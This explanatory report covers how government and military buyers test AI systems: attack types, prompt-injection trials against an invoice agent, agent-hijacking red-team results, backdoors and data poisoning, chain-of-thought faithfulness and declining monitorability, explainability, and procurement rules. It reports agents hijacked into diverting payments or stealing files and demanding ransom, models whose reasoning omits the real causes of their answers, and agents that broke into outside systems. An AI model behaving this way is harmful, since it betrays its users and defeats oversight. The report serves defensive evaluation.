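A reliability test estimates how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. The coast guard's detector might miss one raft in 20 by chance, but a smuggler who learns that it misses rafts under a certain kind of tarpaulin can use that tarpaulin to avoid detection. *White paper* (2026), which discusses how to move civilian AI research into defence, concludes that validating a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves once an adversary is active. That is a little too strong, since a detector that fails in ordinary glare will probably also fail when an enemy shines a bright lamp at it, but one that copes with ordinary glare may still fail against the lamp.

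### Ordinary cybersecurity and attacks on the model

An AI system is also an ordinary computer system, so an attacker can steal a password, exploit a bug or jam a radio link. Security testers have looked for such weaknesses for decades, and the *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide*, from the Pentagon's chief information officer, helps system owners adapt the usual protections to AI. An attack on the model instead exploits what the model has learned, and can make it give the answer the attacker wants even when all the software runs as its programmers intended.

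One operation can involve both. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, separates the route an attack takes from its effect. For example, a hacker could break into a camera by ordinary means and alter its pictures so that the model misreads the scene. Testing for this takes two kinds of expertise, and few people have both. *AI Integrity* (2026), a set of proposals for protecting AI from hidden tampering, observes that traditional red teams typically lack expertise in attacking models, while specialists in model attacks may lack the skills of a hostile state's hackers.

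### Four kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker does | When it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Tampers with the data a model learns from, or with the model itself | Before use, or during retraining | Pictures of trucks labelled "no vehicle" get into the training set of the scouts' drone |
| Evasion | Alters what the model sees so that it gets the answer wrong | In use | A pattern on a truck's roof makes the drone miss the truck |
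| Extraction | Queries a model to copy it or recover its training data | In use | An enemy with a captured drone builds a copy of its detector |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a language model reads | In use | An email tells an assistant to forward the user's files |

Attackers can combine these attacks. They can plant a backdoor by tampering with a model so that it behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a symbol on a roof. An attacker who has extracted a copy of a model can practise evasion on the copy undetected.

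The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems requires live-fire tests to include poisoning, evasion, extraction and "interrogation", which means querying a system to get information from it. Its glossary defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which sounds more like analyzing data than stealing it. The manual does not list prompt injection, presumably because it does not cover generative AI.

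Bastian's diagram of a battlefield system marks eight points of attack, including the landscape where the training pictures come from, the sensors, the database, the model, and the data feed to the deployed model. Testers who receive a finished model and attack only its inputs cover few of these. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said work on these risks had been "overly focused on the model".

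### Turning "secure" into a measurement

A security test can show how a system fared against a specified attacker with specified access and effort, but not that it is secure against everyone. A claim that a system resisted 95 percent of attacks is hard to interpret without details of the attacker's identity, access and effort. Testers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker can see inside the model and "black-box" if the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds "gray-box", for partial knowledge, and "hidden-box", for even less access than black-box.

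Take an imaginary army depot that uses an AI agent to read suppliers' emails, match invoices to orders and update payment records. A fraudster wants the agent to replace a supplier's bank details with the fraudster's own. Before the test, the depot writes down what it will measure:

| Element | For the depot's agent |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Can email the depot and buy the same commercial model, but cannot see the agent's instructions |
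| Attacker's effort | Two people for two weeks |
| Successful attack | The agent changes a supplier's bank details |
| Harm to the mission | A payment goes to the wrong account |
| Detection and recovery | Time until staff notice the change, and time until they correct the records |

Two red-teamers spend their two weeks writing ten hostile emails. Testers then put each email into 50 inboxes that the red-teamers have never seen, and the agent changes the bank details in 60 of the 500 trials, or 12 percent. As with the veterans' chatbot, one attack is much stronger than the average. It works in 30 of its 50 trials, or 60 percent, and a fraudster who had tested the emails beforehand would send that one.

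The 60 percent also needs checking, because the best of ten emails probably did well partly by luck. The testers try that email in 200 new inboxes, and it works 108 times, or 54 percent. This is the most useful estimate of the success rate.

The harm is smaller because a clerk must approve every change of bank details. Clerks approve 27 of the 108 changes, so 13.5 percent of the attempts would divert a payment. At $40,000 a payment, the average loss is $5,400 per attempt.

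Testers then leave the 27 approved changes in a copy of the payment system to see how long staff take to notice them. Half are still unnoticed after nine days, but the depot sends payments after two days. Once staff notice a change, they need six hours to find and correct every record the agent altered. Speeding up the corrections would therefore save little money. Phoning the supplier before the first payment to a new account would save much more, without changing the model.

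A successful attack can look quite different in other systems. *RedPhys* (2026) describes a platform for attacking AI that guides physical machines. It contrasts chatbot tests, which look for toxic or false text, with tests for functional failures such as a faulty plan. The depot's agent could pay the fraudster even if all its replies were polite and truthful.

The depot also has to measure how much its defences disrupt normal work. Suppose a new email filter cuts the best attack's success rate from 54 to 4 percent but blocks 6 percent of genuine invoices. With 1,000 invoices a week, staff would have to handle 60 by hand, which may be acceptable. The 4 percent is provisional, though, because the red-teamers wrote their email before the filter existed.

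### Why a passed test ages quickly

CAISI's *Technical Blog* describes a January 2025 experiment that shows how much difference a fresh attempt can make. The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, studied agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which hostile instructions in an email, file or website lead an agent to do something its user never asked for.

The institute's staff used AgentDojo, a public test set from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the best models at resisting the attacks in the set. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time.

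Staff then worked with red-teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute on new attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the office they target.

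Both tests used the same model, but the 11 percent figure came from attacks that anyone, including the developer, could have looked up, while the 81 percent figure came from attacks by people who had studied the model for weaknesses. A buyer who saw only the 11 percent figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

The institute also looked separately at five hostile tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on one attempt and 80 percent of the time when the attacker had 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough, so the 80 percent figure suggests that the model resisted some tasks quite consistently. An agency would need to know which ones, because resisting the ransom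 task matters much more than resisting the harmless email.

These figures are out of date, since Anthropic has replaced that model several times. More recently, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from early 2026, reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against each model.

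That finding gives a buyer limited information. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so a model that failed only once would have resisted more than 99.99 percent of them. The differences between models are more useful. CAISI found that far more attacks succeeded against some models than others, and that more capable models were not always more secure.

Attacks that worked on the more robust models were also particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A set of attacks collected from weak models could therefore be too easy a test for a strong model.

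Old test sets also become easier because developers can train their models to resist an attack once it is public, so the score on that attack can improve faster than security as a whole. The Department of Defense's manual requires test strategies to identify measures that testers will re-evaluate as threats change. The depot could rerun its ten old emails every week at almost no cost, and hire red-teamers to write new ones twice a year and whenever the agent gets new powers.

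The Army has a similar worry about AI agents that would defend its networks. An official quoted in Lawrence's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) warned that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". These agents are meant to act automatically against intruders, so a hijacked one might do damage before anyone checked its work.

### DARPA's attempt to test battlefield AI

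Most published attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced a two-year programme, SABER, to find out what works in the field. According to the programme's web page, *SABER*, the security risks of battlefield AI in operation "remain largely unknown".

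Bastian, an Army officer who manages the programme, set out to build a red team that the rest of the Pentagon could copy. It would combine physical tricks, attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare. The plan has two nine-month exercises, the first against a ground vehicle that drives itself over rough terrain and the second against a drone. Each exercise includes four experiments that last at least a week each. The red team tries to slow the vehicle down or make the drone's mission fail, with different levels of access and stealth.

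Bastian scores the red team with a formula:

R = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale. The weights a, b and c add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team.

For example, suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, so P is 0.6. With T at 0.4, C at 0.2, and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, R is 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2. If another attack with the same T and C slows the vehicle to 8 kilometres an hour, R rises to about 2.9. This is a 29 percent improvement, compared with the programme's goal of 40 percent by the fourth experiment.

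Including time and cost in the formula is useful because an enemy can use a cheap attack more often. But the weights need careful choice. With the weights in this example, an attack that costs nothing, takes no time and has no effect would score 2.0, almost as much as the attack that cut the vehicle's speed by 40 percent. R also depends on both the attackers' skill and the vehicle's robustness, so a low score could mean either a robust vehicle or an unskilled red team.

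SABER leaves out language models, so it would not cover anything like the depot's agent. It also leaves out work on defending AI systems. DARPA told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense", although the red team will give feedback to the teams whose systems it attacks. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) nevertheless presents one contract as protection for military AI.

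The contracts came roughly a year after the announcement. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice, records an award of $3,888,370 to BAE Systems on February 1, 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER by early December 2026. It may never publish many, because much of the work is secret and contractors need the agency's approval to publish. The operational test office is a partner in the programme, so military testers may learn things from it that the public does not.

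### Checking the supply chain

A system can also arrive with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker can activate with a specific trigger. Most buyers of a large language model cannot inspect its training data, and ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be confident that a system rarely fails in ordinary use. But if none of the trials contained the trigger, they provide no evidence about what happens when an attacker uses it.

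*AI Integrity* recommends that the government pay expert teams to try to compromise AI systems at the leading companies, but says it is unclear how to red-team the poisoning of pre-training data, the huge general collection from which a model first learns. For now, a buyer may learn more from records of where the data came from and who could change it. If the contract provides the training data, as it should for the scouts' drone, testers can also look for mislabelled trucks, or retrain the model without a suspicious batch of pictures and compare the results.

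A more familiar danger is that someone can hide harmful code in a downloadable model's file, and the code runs when a user loads the file. An agency can scan the file, load it first on an isolated computer and check the publisher's digital signature. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it, but the model may already have been flawed, and the publisher may have built it on somebody else's model.

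Congress has banned AI from some suppliers instead of relying on tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a section that prohibits the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and certain others, with case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and evaluation. CAISI has separately found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones. The ban is harder to apply when a vendor has built its product on a DeepSeek model without disclosing it than when the product carries DeepSeek's name.

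Vendor updates can invalidate all these checks. If the vendor hosts the model, the depot's agent may run on a different version on Monday from the one testers attacked on Friday. A contract can require advance notice of updates, a fixed version for an agreed period and a way to return to the previous version. But staying on an old version is also risky, because the update may fix a weakness that attackers already know about.

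### What the 2026 defence act requires

The U.S. defence authorisation act for 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must address threats including model tampering, extraction, prompt injection, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks. It must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and training requirements for staff.

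The Secretary also had to review the department's existing practices and report to the armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report had to cover the risks from AI software that staff use without authorisation, which no test programme would otherwise examine.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is mainly about contractors. It requires the Secretary to develop a security framework for the AI the department acquires, and to make contractors follow it by amending the defence procurement regulations or taking similar action. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering, theft, insider threats and continuous monitoring. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, and it protects training data, source code, model weights and the software used to evaluate the system.

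Neither section sets a maximum success rate for attacks, but Section 1513 gives some guidance on the attacker. Security must be proportional to the risk, and the strictest requirements must protect against the most capable hackers about as well as the rules for national security systems do. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of these requirements against the effect of slowing AI development, so contractors can argue for lighter rules.

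It is unclear whether the department met the June and August deadlines, and neither section requires it to publish the policy or the report. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*, reported on the department's training plans in November.

The contractor rules will probably take longer. Section 1513 required a progress update to Congress by June 16, 2026, but *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the section sets no deadline for the framework or the security requirements. The Pentagon's general cybersecurity certification for contractors, which the framework is supposed to build on, began with a law for 2020 and took years to complete. *FY 2026 NDAA*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, estimates that changes to procurement regulations can take two to four years or longer. By that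 estimate, the rules would arrive between late 2027 and late 2029, or later.

In October 2026, senators from both parties introduced a bill that would set new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). For now, a programme manager who wants advance notice of updates, or permission to attack a vendor's model, has to negotiate it in the contract.

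## Can explainability be tested?

Testers can count missed life rafts and stolen payments, but it is less obvious what they should count when a system must be explainable. "Explainable", "interpretable" and "traceable" can each refer to several different things, and official documents tend not to distinguish between those meanings.

Suppose an air force uses a model to analyse vibration recordings from helicopter gearboxes. The model recommends that mechanics either replace a gearbox or keep it, and it prints a reason, such as a worn bearing. (The example and its figures are invented.) People who call this system explainable could mean any of four things:

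| Meaning | For the gearbox model | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one output | "Replace: worn bearing" | Remove the stated cause and run the model again | Change in the output |
| Insight into how the model works | Engineers know which signals it generally uses | Use that knowledge to predict its behaviour on new inputs | Gain in correct predictions |
| Traceability | Records of the model version, its data, the recording and who signed | Ask an auditor to reconstruct past decisions | Share reconstructed |
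| Predictability | Mechanics know it misses cracks in very cold weather | Ask users what it will do next | Share of correct predictions |

A system can have one of these properties without the others. The fire dispatchers could predict that their smoke detector would raise an alarm in fog, though nobody had explained the model to them. The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can interpret a model's decisions, which could refer to several rows of the table. The Pentagon's "traceable" principle also covers staff's understanding of the technology, so good documentation alone does not satisfy it.

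Traceability is the easiest to test. An auditor can pick 50 past recommendations at random, look for the recording and the model version behind each, and rerun them. If 46 give the original result, the auditor can use the other four to find out what the records lack. Pomales and Charnetzki offer a checklist for whether a system's requirements specify activity logging and prioritize explainable models. The checklist can confirm that logs were required, but the auditor still has to rerun recommendations to find out whether the logs work.

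### Does the explanation match the cause?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Suppose a model recommends replacing a gearbox and gives the reason "worn bearing". To check that reason, engineers filter the bearing's vibration out of the recording and run the model again. Its confidence in "replace" falls only from 92 to 88 percent. They then filter out a faint hum made by the recording equipment at one desert base, and confidence falls to 30 percent. The model has learned that gearboxes from that base usually need replacing. Its recommendation may still be right, but the stated reason is wrong, and the model may do badly once the base buys new recorders.

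Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of experiment for language models. In one case, a short piece of code returned a whole number from 2 to 11, but Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had evidently caused it.

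In Karvonen and colleagues' system, an AI agent looks for odd behaviour in repeated answers to a prompt, then runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited versions of the prompt. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2. One limit of the method is that an edit can change several things at once. The researchers also expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, even when the experiments behind them are sound.

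They also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity provide useful insight. An AI agent had to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models in the main test, and they didn't help agents from two other companies either. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But when the feature did cause the behaviour, the output of the one tool they checked included that causal link only 0.6 percent of the time.

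That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to inspect a model instead of testing it, though the agent could only read the model's internal activity, not alter it. Similar tools have done better at exposing behaviour that researchers trained into a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and had an AI agent look for those behaviours. Tools for inspecting a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read the replies. This is convenient for agencies because most can't see inside the commercial models they rent.

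Asking the model to explain itself is easier still, but there is little reason to think it has special access to its own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved, but a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour just as well.

### Does written reasoning reflect what produced the answer?

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An official could easily mistake this for a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers often check it by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a note that an expert favours answer B, and keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Then they calculate:

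faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all changed answers

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tried six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier researchers found 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, both now old models. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

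The type of hint also mattered. When the hint exploited a model's tendency to agree with people, the reasoning acknowledged it only 53.9 percent of the time. This should worry an agency, because a caseworker who types "I think this claim is fraudulent" is giving the model this kind of hint. Young also cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

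A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. If a vendor shows only the final answer, users will miss most of them. Three grading methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a contract that requires "80 percent faithful reasoning" means little unless it also specifies the grading method.

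Hint tests can only show whether the reasoning mentions a cause that the researchers planted. Other tests change the reasoning itself, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably did not depend on that text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside the model for concepts that were active both when it reasoned in writing and when it answered directly. They removed the shared concepts and measured the effect:

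Δp = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal

If the probability falls only from 0.80 to 0.75, those concepts contributed little to the answer. Wang and colleagues found that this measure often gives different results from measures of how closely the concepts match. A close match is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

Incomplete reasoning can still help catch bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors which read a model's reasoning do far better than those which see only its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning makes a model easier to monitor.

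That advantage may be shrinking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on December 2, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The institute bases this on its pre-release tests of the models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

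OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published three weeks earlier, reports similar evidence. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing anything down. Later training can also give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

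An agency can run a simple version of this test itself. It gives a model the same 200 tasks twice, once with room to reason in writing and once with an instruction to answer immediately. If the model solves 150 with written reasoning and 40 without, it probably needs the written steps for most of the harder tasks. If the next version solves 155 with reasoning and 130 without, the steps provide much weaker assurance, because the model can solve most of the tasks without them. The agency would have to repeat the test for every new version.

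### Do explanations help people predict the system?

A mechanic may not care whether a printed reason is faithful, as long as it helps to anticipate the model's next mistake. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with yes-or-no questions. They showed people and AI judges a language model's answer to one question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and asked what it would answer to a variant, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. In a second phase they added the model's explanation. The measure was:

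gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Explanations helped both people and AI judges. The weaker of two AI judges gained about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger about 15, partly because the stronger already predicted the answers fairly well. Specialists may likewise gain less than typical operators, so testers should use typical operators. Explanations the model wrote after answering helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning, so an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

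DARPA studied such questions in an earlier four-year programme on explainable AI, which completed its first year in May 2018. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes tests of whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and performance. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), DARPA expected explanations to improve a user's mental model (what the user knows about the system), which would then improve performance and produce appropriate trust. DARPA's framework scored both the machine alone and the user and machine together, because a drone that explains itself might be slower but more likely to succeed.

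One of the programme's teams paired people with AI helpers in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports that the team measured how well people played and how well they understood the AI at three stages: alone, with the helper but no explanations, and after explanations. Some players started with "impressively wrong" ideas about the AI. The explanations improved players' understanding of the AI and their joint performance with it, but the team found no significant improvement without them.

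The result is encouraging, but the researchers designed the game so that players who understood the AI's strengths and weaknesses could do better. A benefits clerk with 80 cases to finish by evening has much less reason to study the software.

Testers can also ask users to predict when a system will fail. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment in which people got worse at this as the model and data grew more complicated, even though the task was simple. In another experiment, explanations of a whole model were better for finding its weaknesses than explanations of single outputs. A reason printed beside each recommendation may therefore be the wrong kind of explanation for a mechanic who needs to know when the model fails.

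### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Pomales and Charnetzki distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. A questionnaire can measure trust, but testers have to observe people using a system to learn whether they rely on it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Suppose the air force gives two similar groups of mechanics the same 200 recordings. The model's recommendation is right for 160 of them and wrong for 40, and only one group sees the printed reasons.

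| | Reasons hidden | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics follow a right recommendation | 136 of 160 | 148 of 160 |
| Mechanics override a wrong one | 24 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Recommendations followed | 152 of 200 | 176 of 200 |

With the reasons, mechanics follow the model more often but make no more correct decisions. Two ratios show what has changed:

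under-reliance = right recommendations overridden ÷ all right recommendations

over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations

Under-reliance falls from 15 to 7.5 percent, but over-reliance rises from 40 to 70 percent. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of the mistakes, since wrongly replacing a gearbox wastes it but wrongly keeping one may crash a helicopter.

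Real experiments have found similar patterns. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which 72 people trusted an AI more when it displayed higher confidence scores, but their decisions became no more accurate. That study tested scores rather than explanations, but the same paper also describes work in which explaining individual outputs brought no significant improvement over showing the scores. A study of a clinical decision aid, summarised in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), found that more detailed explanations could increase trust but might also lead doctors to rely on the system too much. Results across the field are inconsistent, so an agency can't assume that its users will respond like those in the StarCraft or clinical studies.

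Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It produces two kinds of mistake. A mechanic may replace a sound gearbox because the model recommended it, or may overlook a grinding noise because the model gave no warning. A fluent explanation can worsen the bias if it makes further checking seem unnecessary.

Testers can measure automation bias by planting errors, as they did for the scouts' drone, but the error rate affects the result. The mechanics in the example saw one wrong recommendation in every five, which would keep most people alert. Suppose the model in service is wrong once in 100 recommendations and a mechanic reviews ten a day. The mechanic will see an error about once every two working weeks, and will probably be less careful. Waiting for 40 errors would take 4,000 recommendations, or 400 days of one mechanic's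 work. Planting a few errors in routine work is quicker, with a second mechanic checking every gearbox before the helicopter flies.

*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* cites a finding that people's understanding and performance depended more on whether they saw a system's accurate or mistaken predictions first than on explanations. Testers should therefore vary this order between participants.

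### What military testers must judge about users

When testers judge whether users can predict and interpret a system's actions, the Department of Defense's manual requires them to cover the system's whole operating range, including when it goes beyond the conditions its designers expected. For example, testers could show the mechanics recordings from an unusually cold morning and ask what the model will recommend before revealing its answer.

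The manual is less helpful on user confidence and workload. It asks testers to evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", but confidence can exist without being deserved, so the over-reliance ratio is more informative. The manual also defines workload as how much work the system can handle, which leaves out how tired its operator gets. Elsewhere it calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, so testers have grounds to measure fatigue too.

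The manual gives no formula for teaming. One reasonable measure is:

team gain = score of people and system together − score of whichever does better alone

If mechanics alone get 72 percent of decisions right and the model alone gets 80 percent, mechanics using the model who also get 80 percent are, on average, no more accurate than the model. The air force might still want a mechanic to sign for each gearbox, but it shouldn't count the signature as a safety check until a test shows that mechanics catch the model's dangerous errors.

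### Is tested performance enough?

O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI must not become more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. They wrote after a series of incidents in which companies' AI agents broke into outside computer systems. The case for requiring explanations is strongest after something has gone wrong. If a gearbox fails in flight after the model recommended keeping it, investigators need to know whether the model missed a sign of wear, the recorder failed, an attacker altered the data or a mechanic ignored a warning. Each cause would involve a different person and need a different repair, and the model's 98 percent success rate doesn't help investigators tell which one occurred. Similarly, someone whose benefit has been stopped needs the reasons for that decision to appeal against it, and an average success rate doesn't provide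 them. Explanations can also warn of failures that no test has covered, as with the hum at the desert base.

Those who think tested performance is enough can reply that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. People are often poor at explaining their own judgements too. Suppose an explainable model misses 5 percent of failing gearboxes and an opaque one misses 2 percent. For every 1,000 failing gearboxes, an air force that insists on the explainable model will leave 30 more in its helicopters. And if the explanations make mechanics more likely to over-rely on the model, the mechanics will also be worse at catching its errors.

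The second argument seems stronger for choosing a gearbox model, as long as the tests resemble real use. It is weaker for deciding who was responsible for a particular crash. But investigators who have the original recording and the exact version of the model can remove the bearing's vibration and see whether the recommendation changes, without depending on the model's own account. An appeals officer could do the same with a benefit claim by changing one fact at a time. For an agent that has worked unsupervised for days, written reasoning would be valuable additional evidence, though Young's results suggest that it may leave out things that mattered.

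The agency has to arrange for this before anything goes wrong. If the vendor has replaced the model and kept no copy, investigators can only experiment on its successor, which may respond to different signals.

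## How do civilian federal agencies test the AI they use?

Civilian agencies, which handle most appeals against stopped benefits, follow memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (the White House's budget office) rather than the Pentagon's manuals. The two most important, both from April 2025, are M-25-21, which covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, which covers how they buy it.

### Which systems agencies must test

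M-25-21 puts its strictest requirements on "high-impact" AI. Vought (2025), the budget office's director, repeats the definition in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. AI is high-impact if its output is the primary basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, privacy, human life, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs or government services. A model that picks out disability claims for denial would qualify, but one that routes help-desk tickets would not.

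Agencies have to judge what counts as the primary basis for a decision, and a human signature shouldn't settle the question. If an official signs every denial but follows the model 98 percent of the time, the model's output determines nearly every case.

Before a high-impact system goes into use, the agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice. It must also write an impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, its data and its likely effects on people, and get a review from someone who did not help develop the system. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies often have no access to a vendor's model or training data, but they can still send the system questions and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. An agency that cannot reduce the risks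 enough must stop using the system.

Most of this continues the Biden administration's policy, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, although the new list of typical high-impact uses omits some that were on the old one.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, applies the rules to its own high-impact AI systems in three steps, which its chief AI officer describes in *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025). Each system's owner writes an impact statement and a plan for testing in real conditions, and then the chief AI officer or a designee carries out an "independent evaluation". The chief AI officer may be independent of the system's owner, but also leads GSA's work on adopting AI.

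### Waivers and inventories

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. At GSA, the AI governance board must also agree, and GSA reports each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days. Brookings notes that agencies must now disclose waivers publicly.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that their high-impact systems met the requirements. They also publish annual inventories of their AI uses, but these are weak evidence of compliance because an entry can record that an agency tested a system without giving the results. Whitman reports that GSA had issued no waivers when it published its plan in September 2025. That could mean that all its high-impact systems met the requirements, but an agency that classified too few systems as high-impact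 would also need no waivers. To tell the difference, an outsider would need the test reports, or at least the agency's reasons for leaving a system out of the high-impact group.

### Testing a product before and after buying it

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025. Agencies must test vendors' proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" and should ask for demonstrations that closely resemble the intended use. Contracts must also let the agency evaluate the product regularly after purchase, for example every three or six months.

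For these later evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. Vought adds that the data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to what the system handles in use. This is essentially the Pentagon's independent test set, applied to office software. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but must then monitor them closely and obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

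The rules on updates are looser. The memorandum only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short.

M-25-22 also exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them. An ordinary word processor that suggests spellings is probably exempt, but one that an agency uses mainly for its AI functions probably isn't. Whether a product is exempt can change after the agency buys it. If a vendor adds a drafting assistant in an update and staff start using it for letters to claimants, the agency may be relying on AI that nobody tested when it bought the software.

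A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, added contract requirements on truthfulness and ideological neutrality for large language models. GSA then wrote a contract clause for AI purchases, which took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" after industry objected. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty.

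The clause strengthens the government's position as a tester by letting it run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and suspend use of the model at any time. The vendor must also report within seven days any material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate. This helps, but a benefits office could still give bad advice for a week before it heard about the change. The vendor may also not notice a decline that shows up only in questions about one agency's rules.

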